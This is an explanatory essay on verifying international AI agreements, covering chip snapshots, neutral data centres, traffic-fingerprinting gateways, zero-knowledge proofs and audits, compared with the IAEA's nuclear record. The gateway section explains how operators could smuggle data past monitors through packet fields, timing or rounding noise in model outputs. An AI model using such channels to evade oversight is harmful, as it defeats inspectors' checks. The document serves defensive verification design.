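*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a scheme meant to let governments check how a rival trained its models without seeing the data or the weights. Much of the later work builds on this scheme.

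A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software pauses at random moments, copies that piece to the developer's own storage and records its hash. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, which consists of the settings, the training data in order and copies of the whole model saved along the way. The developer gives inspectors only hashes of this transcript.

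Inspectors later select chips at random, read the weight hashes recorded on them and look for signs of tampering. The developer must then produce a training transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. A jointly trusted group of chips, cut off from outside networks, repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies of the weights. If they match closely enough, the same chips can check whether the data, the compute and the finished model's abilities were within the rules.

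The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the forbidden run. Suppose that a developer spends 10^26 operations over 30 days, and that inspectors choose from the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, treating each as an H100. At full speed the run needs about 38,600 chips, or 0.19% of the total. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a chance q of about 0.18% of holding incriminating evidence, and for a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need

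n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 1,270 chips a month

That is about 15,400 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so 16 inspectors would be enough. Shavit's own estimate was 232 inspectors to catch runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The guarantee covers only snapshots taken after a run has passed the legal limit, so inspectors would have to set their threshold below that limit to catch a run that barely exceeds it.

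Shavit published only a design, and it doesn't solve the central problem that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the right weights but leaves out the forbidden data. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the check that repeats parts of the training, and a government might be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. But the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows how inspectors will test it, which gives them an advantage. Shavit compares this to the IAEA keeping some of its detection methods secret.

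### A data centre that neither side controls

Two reports published in July 2025 tried to turn such ideas into a system that the United States and China might accept. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, inspect and guard together. It would let the parties check claims about a model without revealing its weights, much as the information barrier was meant to let inspectors check plutonium without seeing classified details.

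While the developer's chips are running, trusted equipment sends the inspectors hashes of the data, code and weights. When the inspectors choose a record to check, the developer sends the real files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form, and the hashes confirm that they are the same files. The inspectors send in their secret tests. A program that both sides have examined runs the tests, and only the results leave the building. If each result is a single pass or fail, a thousand tests reveal a total of 125 bytes, a tiny fraction of a 3-terabyte model. But a fail on a test of cyberattack skills might reveal something to a rival that the developer's government would prefer to hide.

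Some AI chips can already produce such hashes in their protected areas. Adding new functions to chips would take years, and inspectors could not confirm what was in a finished chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also propose narrow-purpose verification hardware, such as network devices that hash the traffic between machines. These devices do not need the most advanced chips, so both sides could oversee production at an older factory. Engineers might be able to design and install some of this equipment with several months of concentrated work.

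The complete system would take longer. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They leave open how much it would cost to equip the network at full scale, and nobody has built the neutral data centre.

In Baker and colleagues' more specific proposal, the inspecting side would supply, secure and operate the chips in the shared room so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control everything that left the room, including radio signals and anything people carried out. The report, written mostly at the think tank RAND and based partly on 18 expert interviews, recommends six largely independent layers of checks so that one failure would not ruin the whole system.

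| Layer | What has been built or tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some are on sale; the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic | Attackers have often broken similar features |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | No full system | The strongest versions need redesigned network hardware |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signs | No full system | Small violations fit within the measurement error |
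| Whistleblower programmes | Established in other fields | A small, loyal team can keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Established in other fields | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Established in other fields | Other states may not believe the findings |

The British pilot ran safety tests in which the testers could not copy the model and the company could not see the tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the pilot used the protected areas of H100 chips, but only for small systems that were not in commercial use. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2024, Intel alone reported 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this type, both its own and AMD's. At $30,000 per chip, replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion.

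The three layers that rely on people would cost far less and could start soon. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model, and any of them might report a violation or accidentally reveal one in an interview. Inspectors could protect trade secrets by asking only questions from an agreed list. But staff may not know what their colleagues are doing, and inspectors will have fewer of them to interview as AI takes over more of the engineering.

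Ansari argues that the realistic aim is hardware that shows whether someone has tampered with it, as an IAEA seal does, and that states should not wait for equipment that nobody can break. That is good advice for equipment that records evidence, because a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate. It is much less useful for equipment that protects the weights, because the thief already has the model by the time anyone notices the damage.

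### Recording everything that leaves

A shared room does not help if the two sides cannot agree on a processor to trust inside the equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that does not need a processor both sides trust. It sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and fingerprints everything that goes in or out by hashing it.

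The gateway first removes places where the operator could hide a message. Internet traffic travels in packets, and each has technical fields that the sender can fill with almost anything. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could encode a message.

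A processor belonging to the inspectors then hashes the contents. It sends the hashes to the inspectors through an optical fibre with a splitter, a passive component that sends part of the light down a second fibre to the operator. This lets the operator confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. Similar splitters let the inspectors watch the operator's components, so each side needs to trust only its own processors.

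The operator has to keep the original data. Inspectors can later pick any hash and demand that the operator send the matching data to a protected facility, which repeats the computation. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If the checks find none, the inspectors would know that the traffic matches the declared work, but not whether that work was safe or whether an undeclared model was running inside without sending anything out.

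So far, Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. An ordinary data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much, although they point to existing equipment that can do comparable work at that speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the labour. This estimate excludes installation across a country's data centres.

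The most serious remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the facility must accept small differences when it repeats a computation, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a 3-terabyte model in a week. Making the computation exactly repeatable would fix this. Software for this already exists, but the operator would have to record exactly how it ran each job. Guards would also have to make sure that data couldn't leave the building by another route, such as a hidden radio.

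### Proofs that keep the weights hidden

Cryptography can let inspectors learn something about a model without a shared building. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a string that fixes them without disclosing them. The inspectors then send a question. The developer returns the model's answer and a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the inspectors' computer checks the proof without receiving the weights. This stops a developer from secretly using a safer model than the committed one to answer the test.

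The calculations used to be far too slow for large models, but they have quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at more than six minutes for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster prover for open models. It also describes FlashProve, a system Anthropic developed around the same time, which hides the weights of a 401-billion-parameter model.

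| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | 183 kilobytes | Nothing |
| Lightweight method | 7 billion | Milliseconds | About 3.4 megabytes | Some of them, in every proof |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 megabytes | A little each time; closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs |
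| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which 16 billion work on each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 megabytes | Nothing |

Sable costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public prices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens. FlashProve runs on a single H100, so if renting one costs $3 an hour, each 1,024-token proof costs less than a cent. Hiding a large model's weights is therefore now affordable for a test of a few thousand questions.

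Proving all of a company's traffic would still take too much computing power. At FlashProve's speed, proving the output of one busy chip that produces 2,000 tokens a second would take about 18 more chips. Inspectors could check a sample of answers instead. One H100 could make proofs for 3,200 short answers in a little over eight hours. By default, though, FlashProve proves only the last token of each answer, with a looser check available for the rest.

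The proofs also apply to a modified version of the model rather than the original. Ordinary AI chips use approximate arithmetic, so these systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted model sometimes behaves differently. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For the proof to apply to the model people use, a developer would have to run its safety tests on the converted version and offer that version to customers.

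Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 512-token check on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover a training run of 10 trillion tokens. Inspectors could use such proofs for spot checks, but they would still need something like Shavit's snapshots to find out what else the developer had trained. A zero-knowledge proof also cannot show that a model's score on a dangerous-skills test reflects its full ability.

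### What auditors can promise today

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Brundage, treats these methods as part of an audit of a whole company. At the first of its four levels, which is possible now, auditors mostly question the model from outside and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The second level can expose carelessness and selective reporting but not a determined fraud. The paper expected auditors to be ready for this level by mid-2026.

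The third level gives auditors access to all the weights and the authority to examine any decision, but the paper warns that someone who expected the company to cheat would not rely on this level when the stakes were very high. Rival governments are in that position, so they need the fourth level, which includes short-notice inspections, several independent teams and the destruction of sample chips to look for hidden changes.

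The paper calls the fourth level infeasible today. In January 2026 it said that auditors might reach that level by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, though it called the date uncertain. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for the second level and several million dollars a year for the top two. Those sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Auditing still lacks tested equipment and enough people whom both sides would trust to use it.

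Friendly governments, such as Britain and Canada, could begin testing now by putting a dummy model with a few planted secrets in a shared data centre. One team would try to smuggle a secret out, and another would try to pass off a different model as the declared one. If either succeeded, engineers could fix the weakness before a real model was at risk.

### What the European Commission can demand

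The European Union already has a legal right to inspect some AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a company for documents. If these do not show whether the company is following the rules, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

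The Commission can require access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and officials and experts must by law protect trade secrets. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

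These powers require developers to cooperate with evaluators, which most of the technical proposals take for granted. They work because companies want to sell in Europe and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. A company that fears a leak has a legal remedy, and the Commission is not building a competing model. If Chinese inspectors copied an American model, or American inspectors a Chinese one, no court could undo the disclosure.

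The AI Act also leaves out much of what rivals would most want to inspect. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market. A government hiding a dangerous model would probably keep it in one of those categories. European access is also one-sided, since American developers have to answer to the Commission but their government gains no right to examine European models. The United States and China would each want to inspect as much as they revealed, and would need the secure rooms and tamper-evident equipment that the Commission can do without.

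## What the nuclear record shows about detection and enforcement

Inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants for more than half a century, and several governments have tried to build a bomb in secret during that time. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after joining the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None got a bomb while it was still a member, although North Korea built one after it left. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because war ended Iraq's programme and an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. They have been good at checking declared activities but much worse at finding hidden ones. Even when they caught a violation, other governments often did little about it.

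### Iraq's undeclared buildings

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which routine inspections did not cover. Iraq also built large undeclared enrichment plants elsewhere. The full programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in the country. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol so that inspectors could look beyond declared material.

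The gap in the older agreements was deliberate. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence for this explanation.

No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of material from a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Baker also concludes that no state has tried, which understates how close Iraq came. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors learned of the plan in 1995, after the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

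### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant and had them analysed.

Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so inspectors can tell when plutonium was separated by measuring how much americium has built up since. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year and about 14% within three. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in which case all the samples would have been the same age. They had several different ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and probably had more of it than it admitted.

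American satellite images then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the extra campaigns. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the NPT. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

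The inspectors had exposed a false declaration within a year of starting work, and other governments had 13 years' warning before the test.

### Syria's bombed reactor

Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in September 2007. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA only afterwards that it had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. The inspectors found traces of uranium, but Syria did not let them return, and the IAEA never demanded a special inspection. Syria also gave false answers to some of the inspectors' questions. For example, Baker reports that Syria said one material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, although the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid.

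Inspectors got their answers only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024 and the new authorities provided the necessary information and access (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA could then confirm that Syria had been building a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, and that it had a plant that made the reactor's fuel and a place where it stored that fuel, according to a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The IAEA's board unanimously closed the case in September 2026, 19 years after the air strike, according to La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*. Syria still has no Additional Protocol in force, and the Danish Foreign Ministry's *IAEA Board of Governors* urges it to change that as soon as possible.

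### Iran before and after the attacks

An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Baker finds it plausible that American intelligence had told the IAEA about the plant first. In 2009 Iran declared another plant, at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced that they had found it.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors more access in Iran than the Additional Protocol alone would have. They could monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, as well as uranium mines and mills, and they inspected some sites daily. Iran also had to get approval for many nuclear imports through a channel under the Security Council. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), Iran kept to the limits at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then reduced its compliance as American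 sanctions tightened. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Newsday reports that inspectors had still visited nearly every undamaged plant at least once by February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped a second time.

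The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report, describes what inspectors had lost. A further report from 13 November found little improvement, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

| Subject | Before the attacks of June 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | The IAEA cannot verify how much is left or where it is |
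| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Inspectors had access | No access; satellite images show some of the damage |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, with a first inspection planned for the next day | The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material |
| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | The IAEA cannot say how many there are |
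| Bushehr power station | Inspectors had access | Inspected in June and September |
| Undeclared material and activities | Questions about several sites unanswered; no Additional Protocol since February 2021 | Iran has not engaged with the IAEA's questions |

By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the timeliness goal for that material is one month. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored much of the stockpile, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

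Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also said it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. The IAEA replied by encouraging Iran to consider gradual measures.

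### How inspectors find what states hide

Baker found that the IAEA repeatedly missed secret programmes under comprehensive agreements without the Additional Protocol. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built undeclared plants under such agreements. As of 2023, Baker knew of no major failure of the stronger system, which includes the protocol.

That clean record comes from very few tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a suspected weapons programme while applying the protocol. Inspectors used it to sample three suspected sites there and found processed uranium at all of them. A system that missed 80% of secret programmes would still detect a single programme one time in five. The protocol may also have deterred other governments from trying, but there is no way to count how many.

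Evaluating a state under the protocol can also be slow. When the IAEA issued its conclusions for 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements, and the figures for 2025 were similar. An unfinished evaluation leaves other governments without full assurance, though it does not mean that the state is under suspicion.

Later events weaken Baker's findings in two ways. First, Syria turns out to have hidden a fuel plant and a fuel store as well as a reactor. Second, Iran's stockpile raises doubts about the accounting of declared material, the part of the system that had worked best. Such accounts are reliable only while inspectors can return to check them, and Iran has prevented that. Inspectors had measured nearly all of the stockpiled uranium but can no longer say that Iran has not diverted it, although there is no proof that it has.

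The IAEA has investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear plants in four states. Tips from national intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Iran, North Korea and Syria. In Iraq, inspectors used the special powers they had after the Gulf War. Baker found no case that began mainly with the IAEA's ordinary procedures. However, there are only four cases, and almost all of this experience comes from states without an Additional Protocol, where inspectors had little power to search for undeclared plants themselves.

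Inspectors are still useful when intelligence agencies find the secret plants. Baker suggests that other governments trust an international finding more than an accusation from a rival. Intelligence can also be wrong. In early 2003, the United States accused Iraq of restarting its nuclear programme. The IAEA investigated and told the Security Council in March that it had found no evidence of this. The inspectors were right, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

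### What the Security Council did

Reports by the IAEA's board to the Security Council have had very different results.

| State | Board's finding | Security Council's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Had already ordered Iraq to give up its programme under the ceasefire | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Called on it to honour its agreement; no sanctions until 2006 | It built nuclear weapons |
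| Syria | June 2011 | Took no action | Syria cooperated after its government fell |
| Iran | September 2005, reported in February 2006 | Sanctions from 2006 to 2010 | The 2015 deal |
| Iran | June 2025, reported in September 2026 | Met in October 2026 | Dispute continues |

The Security Council acted most forcefully against Iraq, which had just lost a war, and imposed sanctions on Iran when all five permanent members were willing to allow them. By September 2026 that agreement had broken down. The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran again, with Russia and China among the opponents, and the Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on the issue in late October, but Russia disputed the meeting's legality (Press TV, *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality of nuclear meeting at UN*, 2026).

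Even getting the case to the Council took 15 months. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, explained that the board had delayed the report to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

The 2015 deal included an unusual procedure, known as snapback, to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto of that resolution would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and by their account it restored six earlier resolutions against Iran.

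Snapback could restore the UN sanctions on Iran but could not make every state apply them. In September 2026, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia argued that the Council's authority over the issue had expired in October 2025.

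### Why good inspection is not enough

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) argues that inspectors can supply trusted facts but that enforcement depends on the interests of powerful states. Iran accepted the 2015 deal after years of sanctions, and the deal weakened when one powerful state changed its position. Wasil finds the same problem with chemical weapons. The organisation that inspects for them suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Syria had Russia's support and the Security Council took no stronger measures.

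Because compliance rises and falls with politics, Wasil would judge an AI agreement partly by what researchers could learn about controlling advanced AI while the agreement lasted. Wasil does not conclude that verification is useless. This standard is reasonable for a temporary agreement but less reassuring for a certificate that is supposed to keep dangerous models out of use indefinitely.

Brundage draws a similar lesson from the June 2025 attacks on Iran. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but the attacks went ahead anyway. The remaining disagreement, which apparently divided even the United States and Israel, was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem, because inspectors can measure enrichment much more easily than establish a government's intentions.

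Iran is an imperfect test of Brundage's point, since inspectors had been working with reduced access for four years when the attacks began. Brundage accepts that the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived. But the deal failed because a government withdrew from it, which better inspection would not have prevented.

The deal was also designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage warns that the equivalent period for AI could be months, hours or even seconds. If it were only hours or seconds, governments could not negotiate a response in time and would have to agree on one beforehand.

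### What this means for certificates

A rule that covers only the models developers submit would repeat the weakness of safeguards before 1991. Like the accounts of Iraq's reactor fuel, a register of certificates can be accurate and still omit anything undeclared. The certifying body should limit its conclusion to the models it has seen, as the IAEA limits its conclusion to declared material in states without an Additional Protocol. If governments want a broader assurance, the agreement has to give inspectors the right to follow up credible evidence of an unsubmitted model.

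The agreement also needs to state what happens when a model fails, when a developer uses one without a certificate, and when inspectors lose the access they need. Without that access, inspectors will often be unable to prove a violation. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's board can act when the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted material. A certificate could likewise lapse after a fixed period without access, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

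That period would have to be short. The board took 454 days to move from its 2025 finding on Iran to a report to the Security Council. A company releasing a model every twelve days would release about 38 in that time. An agreement could require the developer to suspend a model as soon as it failed, with a quick appeal to correct mistakes. False alarms would then cost companies money, and governments would have to decide in advance how many to tolerate.

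Referring violations to the Security Council would not work against the two leading AI powers, because the United States and China can each veto any measure against themselves. A default rule like snapback would avoid the need for a vote, but each government would still have to enforce any suspension on its own companies.

If a government refused, the other side could stop observing its own limits, which is roughly how the INF Treaty ended. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia, 26 years after the treaty took effect, of secretly developing a banned missile, and later withdrew. Withdrawal punished the violation but also removed the limits on both countries. An AI agreement would need smaller penalties that states could apply first, such as the restrictions on trade and chip exports that Trager and colleagues propose.
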